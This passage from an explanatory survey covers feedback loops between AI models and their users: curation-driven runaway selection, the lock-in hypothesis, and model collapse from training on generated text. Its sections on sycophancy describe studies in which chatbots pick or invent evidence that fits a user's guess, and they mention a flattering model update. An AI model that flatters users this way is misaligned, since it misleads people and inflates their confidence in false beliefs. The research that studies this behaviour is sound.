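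This is path dependence, as in the earlier calculation of strictness about promises, but the end point is more extreme. In that calculation, the raters and the model met in between, at 65. Under curation, the better-liked advice keeps gaining until it is the only advice left. Biologists call a similar process runaway selection, in which a preference and the preferred trait strengthen each other.

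### Reference data as an anchor

Reference data can make the starting point irrelevant. Two copies of the loop may begin with different models and users but receive the same reference data in every round. Any difference between the new models must then come from the curated part of their training data. If this part is small enough, it passes on only some of the previous difference, so the copies grow more alike each round and approach the same equilibrium.

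To say how small is small enough, Wei and colleagues calculated two worst-case limits. L_p limits how much curation can magnify a difference between two models, and L_w limits how much a difference in tastes can add:

L_p = 2 exp(2τ) × (2 + exp(2τ))

L_w = 2τ exp(4τ)

The theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if η(L_p + 2L_w) is less than 1, where η is the share of curated outputs in the training data. When τ is 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the guarantee holds only if that share is less than 1/357, or about 0.3 percent. The experiments used a τ of 5, which lowers the limit to about one part in ten billion. Even one curated picture in a training set of 5,000 would exceed it.

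A real loop can tolerate far more than this. In the example with two kinds of advice, if the reference data contain equal amounts of each, the equations have a single equilibrium as long as curated outputs make up less than two-thirds of the training data. When τ is 5, the limit is 29 percent. Wei and colleagues also say that η can be larger in practice, because their limits assume the worst case.

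A smaller amount of reference data can keep both kinds of advice from disappearing without removing path dependence, so which kind gets the larger share still depends on the starting point. If 80 percent of the data are curated and 20 percent are reference data divided evenly between the two kinds, their shares end up at about 81 and 19 percent. A developer who checked only that both kinds remained could therefore miss that an accident of the starting point had decided which one dominated.

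An anchor strong enough to remove path dependence also removes any lasting influence from users' original tastes. At the single equilibrium, users' tastes match the average features of the outputs, which depend on the reference data, η and τ. With enough evenly divided reference data, users who started at (0.6, 0.4) end at (0.5, 0.5), and so do users who started at (0.1, 0.9). Users' final tastes therefore follow the developer's choice of reference data. That data could be a record of what people thought before the model influenced them, but the mathematics is the same for any other collection.

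Wei and colleagues treat this as a design opportunity. They looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8 percent or more of a model's pictures, even though users wanted airplanes. When half the training data was drawn evenly from all ten classes, the four protected classes each ended up between 5.9 and 7.7 percent. A reference set made almost entirely of those four classes kept each above 8 percent while supplying only a third of the training data. It cost a third less than an even mix that also met the target. The same method could protect minority opinions in a language model, but someone would have to list the opinions worth protecting. The researchers acknowledge that it could also be used to filter out particular content.

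### What the experiments add

Wei and colleagues ran the loop on CIFAR-10 with simulated users, whose tastes a program represented as numbers. In each of 20 rounds, a model generated 10,000 pictures, the program selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on a mixture of the selected pictures and real photographs.

| Users' starting taste | Reference data | Result after 20 rounds |
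|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | None | Airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% |
| Cats | None | Cats took over |
| Airplanes | 90% | All ten classes stayed close to equal |
| Cats | 90% | All ten classes stayed close to equal |

The results match the theory's general predictions but give little evidence about drifting tastes. The drift rate β was only 0.01, so after 20 rounds users kept 82 percent of their original tastes (0.99 to the 20th power). Users with fixed tastes would have produced nearly the same takeover, as they did for Ferbach and colleagues. The researchers note that tastes changed similarly at every level of reference data, and that η accounted for the different outcomes.

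For the same reason, the runs with 90 percent reference data hadn't reached a shared equilibrium. The two models produced similar mixtures of pictures, but the update rule implies that one group of users still strongly preferred airplanes and the other cats. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't cover these runs, since their η of 0.1 is about a billion times the limit for a τ of 5. They show that a large share of real data can keep a model's output steady for 20 rounds even when its users consistently favor one kind of picture.

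A run with a β of 0.3 tested drift more directly. Tastes first spread out toward the model's even mixture, which weakened selection. As airplanes became more common, tastes returned to them and selection grew stronger again, much as users' taste for the promise dipped and recovered in the example with two kinds of advice. Airplanes still took over, but more slowly.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news articles on four topics. Without reference data, when simulated users preferred sports, over 90 percent of the model's writing was about sports within ten rounds. When they preferred science and technology, that topic took over instead. Reference data again limited the takeover. But even when GPT-2 trained only on an equal mixture of the four topics, it didn't write about them equally often, and world news reached little more than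 a third of its expected share. Reference data can therefore pull a model toward a different mix of topics than its developer intended, because the model doesn't reproduce its training data exactly.

### Reasons, disagreement and facts

In the equations, users' tastes move toward whatever the language model produces at the same rate, whether it gives them a good argument or merely repeats itself. If people resisted bad advice and accepted good advice, β would depend on the quality of what they read. Wei and colleagues suggest a version in which the rate of change depends on how users' tastes compare with the outputs, but an output can be close to what users already like without giving them a good reason to change their tastes.

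The equations also use one set of tastes for all users, although disagreement between users can protect variety. Suppose half of the users have tastes of (1, 0), half have tastes of (0, 1), and these tastes never change. If the promise's share rises to 60 percent, the two groups' picks bring it down to 58 percent in the next round and eventually back to half, even without reference data. Users who prefer the less common advice seek it out among the candidates, which keeps it in the training data.

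This protection lasts only as long as the disagreement does. Wei and colleagues propose, but don't analyse, an extension in which several groups of users see the same model's outputs and drift toward them. If all the groups drift at rate β, the difference between any two is multiplied by 1 − β in every round. People who use the same chatbot would slowly lose the differences that had kept its advice varied.

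Users who disagree may also choose different chatbots. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a simulation in which people favour models close to their own politics, tend to stay with the model they used last, and pull it toward their views through feedback. This could preserve disagreement across society while narrowing the range of views within each group's feedback loop.

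Finally, the equations leave out the effect of facts on users' tastes. A user who skips her brother's move and sees how hurt he is may come to value promises more, whatever her chatbot recommends. Suppose that such experience draws users' tastes toward (0.6, 0.4) in every round, while the outputs of a model that almost always recommends the concert draw them toward (0, 1). The model can begin to recommend keeping the promise more often only if users' taste for it settles above one half, which requires experience to pull more than five times as strongly as the model's outputs.

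In the earlier calculation about fading influence, a much weaker pull was enough because the model moved toward its raters' position. Curation responds only to which advice users prefer, so a pull too weak to change which they prefer leaves the concert in place.

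## Users and a model that count each other's opinions as evidence: the lock-in hypothesis

In the equations for drifting tastes, users moved toward a chatbot's outputs without any evidence that the outputs were right. People who do gather evidence can also go wrong in a feedback loop if they count the same evidence more than once. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that chatbots and their users make this mistake together. They expect that when a population and a chatbot learn from each other, the population will eventually converge on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change, a state they call lock-in.

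*The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm* contains a mathematical proof, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations. The proof shows how lock-in could happen, but the other two give only weak evidence that it does.

### How an opinion comes back as evidence

Suppose 100 users want to know how often people find other help when a friend cancels on moving day. The sister might want to know this before she breaks her promise, and a survey could answer it, unlike the question of what she ought to do. In each round, every user gets one new estimate from experience, such as hearing how some friends' moves went. A single estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, but the errors are random, so the average of a user's own estimates gradually approaches the truth.

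The users also consult a chatbot, and each round goes as follows:

1. Every user tells the chatbot their combined belief, which includes what they learned from it earlier, and how confident they are.
2. The chatbot merges the 100 reports into one summary and gives it to everyone.
3. Each user averages the summary with their own observations, giving more weight to whichever has more confidence behind it.

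Step 3 is wrong only because the summary does not come from an independent source. It contains the user's own earlier report and reports from people who had read earlier summaries. Users therefore count old observations again, then report their inflated confidence back to the chatbot. Qiu and colleagues think this happens in practice because users see chatbots as objective third parties and developers treat people's preferences as independent of the model.

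Two trust weights determine how strongly the users and the chatbot reinforce each other's opinions. The weight λ1 is how much the chatbot counts each user's report, and λ2 is how much each user counts the chatbot's summary. At a weight of 1, the other side's confidence is accepted in full, while at 0.1, ten claimed observations count as one.

Suppose λ1 is 0.1 and λ2 is 0.2. After the first round, each of the 100 users has one observation, so the summary has the confidence of 10 observations (100 × 0.1). In the second round, each user counts the summary as 2 observations (10 × 0.2) and adds 2 of their own. If a user's own observations average 50 percent and the summary is 44 percent, their new estimate is 47 percent, with the confidence of 4 observations.

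If every user becomes more confident by one observation, the chatbot's summary gains 100 × λ1, and each user then gains λ2 times that amount. Qiu and colleagues write N for the number of users plus the chatbot, so each unit of confidence comes back as (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 units. The echo dies out if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

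With 100 users, mutual trust of 0.1 is enough to reach the threshold. The table shows how one user's confidence, measured in observations, develops on either side of it. The values are calculated with reporting and summarizing combined into one step, whereas the published equations use two, and with the chatbot making no observations of its own.

| Round | User's own observations | All users' observations | Confidence if the product is 0.5 | Confidence if the product is 2 |
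|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 500 | 8 | 57 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 18 | 2,036 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 38 | 2,097,130 |

By round 10 in the last column, each user is as confident as if they had seen 2,036 observations, although the whole group has made only 1,000.

### Why early errors last

Above the threshold, echoed confidence grows exponentially, while each user gains only one real observation per round. When the product is 2, the first round's observations end up with half the weight in everyone's combined belief, the second round's with a quarter and the third round's with an eighth. These shares hardly change however long the process runs, so later observations can't outweigh an early error. When the product is 0.5, old and new observations count almost equally and errors average out.

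Qiu and colleagues prove this for groups of any size. Their theorem is stated for users' private averages, but the proof in the appendix concerns combined beliefs. The private averages always converge on the truth, because the chatbot doesn't affect them. Combined beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 below the threshold and probability 0 above it. At the threshold they still converge on the truth, but users become overconfident. The trust weights can also vary over time, as long as they change slowly and the product stays above 1 by some fixed margin.

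The theorem doesn't give the size of the group's error. In the example, the average of 100 first-round estimates is typically off by 1 point, and the final belief is off by about 0.6 points. That is a small error, but the users' confidence after 20 rounds implies an error of less than 0.01 points. If they had pooled their 2,000 observations correctly, the error would have been about 0.2 points and still shrinking.

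Lock-in does more damage when early errors aren't random. If a widely shared story made all 100 users overestimate by 20 points in the first round, half of that error would remain permanently. An opinion the chatbot acquired in pretraining could also persist. Suppose the true figure is 40 percent but the chatbot starts at 90 percent, and each user counts its opinion as one observation in the first round. That opinion then permanently keeps a fifth of the weight, and the group ends up near 50 percent. Below the threshold, the opinion's influence would fade.

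### Whether real chatbots and users fit the equations

The threshold looks easy to cross, since a million users would reach it with mutual trust of 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust each report less as a group grows, so a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

The threshold also depends on the chatbot adding up its users' confidence. If it reported a typical user's confidence instead, λ1 would be 1/100 for 100 users, the product would equal λ2, and lock-in would require users to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Reward models are closer to this case, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the gap between two answers' scores is about 1 whether 73 of 100 raters prefer the first answer or 73,000 of 100,000 do. A chatbot may still sound more certain than its raters were, but adding raters doesn't automatically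 make it sound more certain.

Economists have studied the users' part of this mistake for longer. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (2003), DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel assumed that people don't account for repetition in what they hear, and showed that a person's influence on a group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are.

People seem to overcount repeated messages, though less than the lock-in equations assume. In an experiment reported in *Influence of Repetition through Limited Recall* (2022), participants read feeds in which some messages appeared up to six times. Overcounting grew more slowly with each repetition, and after six it averaged one extra message. Participants also overcounted less when they disagreed with the sender or knew which question they would have to answer. If people discount a chatbot's repetitions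 in the same way, λ2 will fall as the repetitions accumulate. But a chatbot's summary has new wording each time and doesn't show whose opinions it contains, so users may not recognize it as a repetition.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested whether people learn less when a chatbot's evidence depends on their own guess. They told 557 participants that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers and gave 2-4-6 as an example. Participants guessed the rule, then saw another example from a chatbot, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two. If a chatbot responds to this guess with 8-10-12, its example fits the rule, but it chose that example because of the guess.

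| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the guess | 29.5% |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% |

The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person would be misled by examples drawn from their own guess if they believed the examples were independent. The experiment supports the first step of the lock-in argument for a single conversation. The chatbot didn't learn from its users, so the experiment doesn't test whether their confidence would grow from one round of training to the next.

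### A simulated population

Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people and an "authority" they consulted. They wanted to see whether beliefs expressed in ordinary language would behave like those in the equations. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum. The topics were population decline, campaign finance, the quality of public discourse since Donald Trump's election in 2016, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a cancer diagnosis. The authority read opinions from the group and gave its own, and each person then updated theirs. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

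Opinions converged on all four topics, ending near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they started divided around an average of 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report similar results across eight runs.

Several features of the design could have produced the convergence without double counting. The instructions described the authority to the simulated people as an expert and required them to take an unambiguous stance. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, which would reduce variety in any case. Since one small model played every part, a tendency of that model could also have pushed all 100 people the same way. Runs in which the authority ignored the group would show how much of the convergence came from the loop.

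A score near the end of the scale doesn't necessarily mean an extreme opinion. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the fairly mild view that staying on the court had been her personal choice and didn't diminish her legacy. The researchers also noticed some opinions becoming more hedged, such as a shift from blaming Trump for worse public discourse to blaming society, politics and the media.

The simulated people never received new evidence, so the experiment shows that their opinions converged, but not whether evidence would have changed their minds. Qiu and colleagues say they want future simulations to include new evidence.

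A simulation can easily create lock-in by accident, as one design the researchers abandoned shows. In that design, users edited a shared list of 100 statements, which the chatbot then read. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list: research integrity in one and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. The program kept only the first 100 statements after each update, and when the researchers removed this limit, the effect disappeared. They concluded that the limit was the main cause and dropped the design.

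### Real conversations with ChatGPT's models

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a public dataset of conversations on a website that offered access to the models behind ChatGPT. The data cover 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over a year, though the GPT-4 records have a four-month gap. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations, most of which seemed to come from automated programs.

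They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged the more than five million concepts in a tree that groups related ones into branches. Their main analysis kept only the 2.5 percent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. To measure variety, they repeatedly picked two random concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing both. Abortion and euthanasia might share a small branch on medical ethics, while abortion and fasting might share only a very large one. Larger shared branches give a higher variety score, which ranges from 0 if all the concepts are identical to 1 if every pair is unrelated.

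This score measures what people write about, which may have little to do with what they believe. Two users who ask about abortion can hold opposite views, and a population could lock in one opinion on every subject while discussing as many subjects as before. The score is also very sensitive to repetition. It falls from 1 to about 0.45 if one pair in a thousand is the same concept twice and the rest are unrelated. An election that gets many people asking about the same candidate could lower it considerably.

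The researchers tested whether variety fell over time, whether the trend turned downward when the site switched to a new model version, and whether heavy users' own messages became less varied after these switches.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, value-laden concepts | Fell with GPT-4, rose with GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Change of trend at three version switches | Downward at all three on the main measure; at the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, significant on only two of six measures |
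| Heavy users' own messages after version switches | Lower on all six measures, significantly so on two |

The first result is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing of values. Qiu and colleagues doubt that such a large difference in moral and political concepts arose because people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other. In the third test, the two significant results came from measures that the researchers had treated as secondary because those measures ignore most of the tree's structure. On the main measure, an effect at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance 7 percent of the time.

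The WildChat data may not be a fully independent test of the hypothesis, either. In a workshop abstract, Qiu and colleagues write that a loss of variety in real ChatGPT usage prompted the study. If they first saw that loss in WildChat, some of the agreement between the data and the hypothesis is to be expected.

### What a bend in the trend can show

The second test, which gives the hypothesis its best support, uses a regression kink design. It fits one curve to the data before a version switch and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes at the switch. For example, variety might fall by 0.01 a month before the switch and 0.03 a month afterward, without any jump on the day itself. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, change smoothly, so a sharp change in slope at the switch suggests that the new version caused it.

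This reasoning is less secure when the data are collected over time. News, school terms and holidays can also bend a trend, and a trend that was already curving can look as if it has a kink. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and call their results early-stage evidence. Running the same test on dates when the model version did not change would show how often kinks appear without a version change.

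A new version could have caused the bend for reasons other than OpenAI training it on users' narrowed beliefs. It may have been better at certain tasks, or its answers may have been less varied for some unrelated reason. Users often pick up concepts from the answer they have just read and use them in their next message, so narrower answers would quickly produce narrower messages. This would show that a model influences its users, as the experiments on moral judgment did, but not that the users had influenced the model.

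The first two GPT-3.5-turbo versions in the data, 0301 and 0613, are dated about fifteen weeks apart. For the whole loop to explain the bend at that switch, the March version would have had to change what people believed, and OpenAI would have had to collect their changed judgments or writing and train the June version on them, all within that time. Fine-tuning on user feedback might be fast enough, since OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 shows that user ratings can help change a model's behaviour in a single update. Pretraining is a much less likely route, because a few months of chatbot-influenced writing would be a small part of a model's training text. WildChat does not record what OpenAI used, and Qiu and colleagues note that the company may not have trained on these conversations.

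The paper doesn't establish with certainty why variety fell when versions changed. To find out, an AI company could train two versions of a chatbot, one on recent user feedback and the other on feedback from before the chatbot's release, and assign users to them at random. If the loop narrows people's beliefs, users of the first version should come to agree with one another more and respond less to new evidence.

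### What would break the loop

In the equations, the simplest remedy is for users to tell the chatbot only what they have observed themselves, so that no summary contains an earlier one. In the example with a product of 2, a user's confidence after 20 rounds would then match 58 observations instead of about two million. For preference data, developers could ask raters for their own experience or reasons as well as their verdict, although raters may not remember which of their reasons first came from a chatbot.

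Users could also give less weight to a chatbot whose replies depend on their own opinions. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated perfectly rational users to see how much this would help. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. Sometimes the chatbot picks or invents evidence that supports the user's opinion, and otherwise it reports a randomly chosen fact. The researchers counted how many users became at least 99 percent sure of something false.

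When the chatbot always flattered users and they didn't suspect it, half of them went wrong. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them, and estimated how often from its replies, went wrong much less often. They still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot when 10 to 50 percent of the replies were flattery. Above 50 percent, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made these suspicious users go wrong more often, probably because selected facts are harder to recognize as flattery than invented ones.

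Under the lock-in hypothesis, a model's opinions depend partly on those of its users. Real users would probably find this dependence even harder to detect than flattery. A flattering chatbot repeats what the user has just said, whereas a model trained on many people's judgments returns an opinion that the user may have helped form months earlier, mixed with everyone else's.

Evidence from outside the loop helps most if it comes early. In the example, moving a user halfway to a different answer would take about 2,000 independent observations after 10 rounds and about two million after 20. Real people might change their minds sooner, because they can lose trust in a chatbot that their experience keeps contradicting. If enough users do, the loop weakens. Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of people, for example through reinforcement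 learning with verifiable rewards.

Training the chatbot more slowly, or on fewer people, might also help. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analysed a population in which each person receives one piece of evidence at the start and then repeatedly averages other people's opinions with an AI's summary of them. Everyone eventually agrees, but not necessarily on the average of the original evidence. If the society is divided into a majority and a minority, each talking mostly among themselves, the majority's evidence gets too much weight. A developer could correct this by giving the minority's opinions more weight in training, but would have to choose the weights without knowing exactly how divided the society is or how much each group relies on the AI.

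Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the AI updates quickly, practically no choice of weights improves learning in every situation they considered, compared with having no AI, but some choices do if the AI updates slowly enough. Separate AIs for separate topics improved learning at any speed. In that part of the analysis, though, each AI trained only on the group with first-hand evidence about its topic, so a developer would have to know which group that was.

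Slower retraining doesn't help in every model of the loop. In Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, errors spread among people, enter an AI's training data and return in its outputs. Their condition for errors to die out can be written as

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ × (1 − κ)] < 1

Here δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, α is how much people amplify errors when they repeat them, and κ is the share of the AI's errors that a filter removes before people see them. Suppose δ is 0.2, μ is 0.5 and α is 1.8. Without a filter, the left side is 1.12 and errors grow. A filter that removes 40 percent of the AI's errors lowers it to 0.96. It would fall almost as far without a filter if people caught or forgot 30 percent of errors instead of 20. The speed of retraining doesn't appear in the condition, so retraining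 less often only delays the growth.

The filter in these equations moves the AI's outputs closer to a known truth. A developer could use a survey to approximate that truth for the question about moving day, but not for the question of whether the sister ought to keep her promise.

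## Repeated training on model-generated text

The loops described so far pass through people's approval or beliefs, but a model can also learn from text that an earlier model wrote and nobody judged, for example when a web crawler collects a chatbot's essays. Each new model then copies some of its predecessor's mistakes and adds its own. Researchers call the resulting degradation, especially the loss of rare content, model collapse. They disagree about how likely it is, and few have measured how it affects values.

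### Copying a bell curve

Suppose people's views on how strictly promises bind follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its average and variance (the average squared distance from the average) describe it completely. A very simple model estimates both numbers from the views of n people. It then generates n new views, and the next model estimates the two numbers from those alone.

The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the average and variance that make the sample most probable. Its variance comes out slightly too small, because it measures distances from the sample's own average, which fits the sample better than the true average does. After t rounds,

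expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, each round removes 1 percent on average, and about 37 percent remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) uses the theory of random walks to show that the variance of almost every run still shrinks to zero. Each round's error multiplies the variance left by the previous round, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

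The average view also drifts, because each sample's average differs slightly from the last. After 100 rounds with the corrected estimate and n = 100, the expected squared distance between the average and its starting point equals the original variance. A late model may therefore produce a narrow range of views around the wrong centre.

Distinct opinions can vanish in the same way. If 1 percent of texts express an opinion, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37 percent chance of not including it. A model that exactly reproduces a sample without it will never express that opinion, and neither will its successors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that a loop of this kind ends with a single surviving item, and that each item's chance of surviving equals its original share. Biologists call the equivalent process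 genetic drift.

Larger samples lose variety more slowly. If we measure variety as the chance that two random texts take different sides, it is also multiplied by 1 − 1/n in each round, where n is the number of texts sampled. With a million texts on a question, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01 percent of that variety. Sampling error therefore mainly threatens views that few texts express and questions that few people write about.

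### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it on Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token passage in those articles, the trained model then generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process.

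The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when later models trained on none of the original articles, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of them.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" distinguishes two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare content, which an average score can hide. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. One prompt in the experiment was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled passage about Revival architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black,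 white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later models also produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would almost never have produced. Collapse can therefore add errors as well as remove variety. Shumailov and colleagues point out that improbable content often matters to marginalized groups.

### Adding to the data instead of replacing it

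Developers usually keep their old text when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what difference this makes by training a series of small language models on simple children's stories. In some runs, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, and the error on the original kind of story rose from round to round. In others, the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, and the error stayed level or fell.

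They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a line or its equivalent in more dimensions to noisy data. Each round generates new data from the last fit and adds fresh noise. If the new data replace the old, every round's noise contributes fully to the error. If they join the old data, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much. The error is squared, so that batch contributes 1/i². After n rounds, the error as a multiple of the first model's is

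- with replacement: n
- with accumulation: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64

A larger dataset alone doesn't have this effect. If each round discards the old data but generates a bigger batch than the last, the terms become 1/i instead of 1/i², and their sum grows without limit.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger batches | Add to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
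| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Accumulating data also keeps the bell curve from collapsing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a formula by Kazdan and colleagues for the share of the variance that, on average, remains indefinitely. For n = 100, the share is 98.4 percent.

A model can lose detail even when its error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. Accumulation also keeps a model close to its first dataset, whether people or other models wrote it. The children's stories they treated as real data, for example, came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

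### How much harm a little generated text can do

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, were more pessimistic about mixing real and generated data. In their analysis of regression, a model can stop improving as its dataset grows even if only 1 percent of the data is generated. They studied a single round of training in which the generated data differ systematically from the real data.

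The strictness scale from earlier sections shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose that people's writing about promises averages 60 and a chatbot's averages 90. If the chatbot wrote 1 percent of the training text, the whole collection averages 60.3, and a model that learns it perfectly ends up at 60.3. Ten times as much text in the same proportions would give the same result. When data are plentiful, the extra error is roughly

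(share of generated data)² × (mismatch between generated and real data)

In the example, this is 0.01² × 30², or 0.09. Strong collapse in this sense sets a minimum error, which can be very small. That minimum rises quickly with the generated share. If a chatbot wrote 10 percent of the text, it would pull the model to 63.

Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved in *When Models Don't Collapse* that, when data accumulate across rounds, a model fitted by maximum likelihood can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided each round adds enough samples. Their proof also requires that probabilities change smoothly with the model's parameters, that no parameter setting makes some outputs impossible, and that the data carry information about every parameter.

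Without such conditions, accumulation can fail very quickly. Barzilai and Shamir constructed cases in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though the original data are still in the training set. They think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. Their counterexamples therefore show that accumulation is not always safe, but they don't imply that it is likely to fail in ordinary language models.

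Part of the dispute is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some are about rising error on real data, others are about the loss or distortion of content, and another is about a change in how much a model gains from additional data. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising.

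The interpretation of Shumailov's results also depends on the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues note that perplexity in the Wikipedia experiment levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. In the bell-curve proof, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the average wanders, not because the variance shrinks. They conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers deleting their old data, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat.

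### Fresh data, frozen models and filters

Work from 2026 has made the conditions for stability more precise. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied the type of model behind many image generators. In each round, a share α of the training data is fresh, meaning newly drawn from the original source. If each round's errors are small, an error made m generations ago counts in proportion to

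(1 − α)^(2m)

An error from three generations back keeps about 1.6 percent of its weight when half the data is fresh, and 53 percent when a tenth is. In a simulation of 20 generations, the output stayed stable with 90 percent fresh data and gradually scattered with 10 percent. For text about promises, the formula assumes that people whose views the model hasn't changed keep writing new text.

Models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network and work out when a model's error stays under control. The error stays under control if every model it learns from, directly or through others, has some connection to a stable source, which can be either real data or a frozen model (one that has stopped changing). A model can therefore train entirely on generated text without collapsing, but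 a frozen model's errors can persist throughout the network.

Selecting which generated samples to keep can undo the protection that comes from keeping old data. Qiao and colleagues consider organizations, such as hospitals, that can't share their records, so each one checks generated data against its own small, unrepresentative collection. If a filter keeps only the generated samples closest to some target, the variance falls to zero even when all the old data remain.

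For the bell curve, suppose that the target is the original average, the samples are very large, and the filter keeps the half of each new batch closest to the target. About 14 percent of the variance then remains after 10 rounds and 2 percent after 100. Without the filter, almost all of it would remain. Qiao and colleagues compare this process with curation by users, which also favours outputs near an ideal.

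A filter can also do damage before training begins. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied statistical methods that first choose which variables to use and then fit a model to them. When earlier models supplied the labels, the first step could discard variables that mattered, and fitting a model to the rest could not make up for the loss. A filter that used an earlier model to judge the quality of training text might likewise discard text that expresses an unusual moral outlook, though Zhang and Chen did not test text filters.

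In practice, developers combine growing amounts of real and generated data. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models, whose training text grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists other measures, including watermarks that let developers recognize and remove generated text. According to OpenAI's public training summary, cited earlier, GPT-6 Astra's training data includes text from three earlier GPT models. Astra is still highly capable, so training on generated text doesn't have to ruin a model's abilities.

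### Three ways to lose a minority view

A minority view can disappear from a model because of sampling error, because people approve of it less, or because of how the model selects words, and these causes work at very different speeds.

Suppose that 20 percent of 10,000 texts advise going to the concert and the rest advise keeping the promise. If each model reproduces the proportions in its training texts apart from sampling error, the share advising the concert will typically move about two percentage points up or down over 30 rounds. If users instead choose which texts enter the next round, with the slight preference for the promise from the earlier curation example, that share will fall to about 0.06 percent after 30 rounds.

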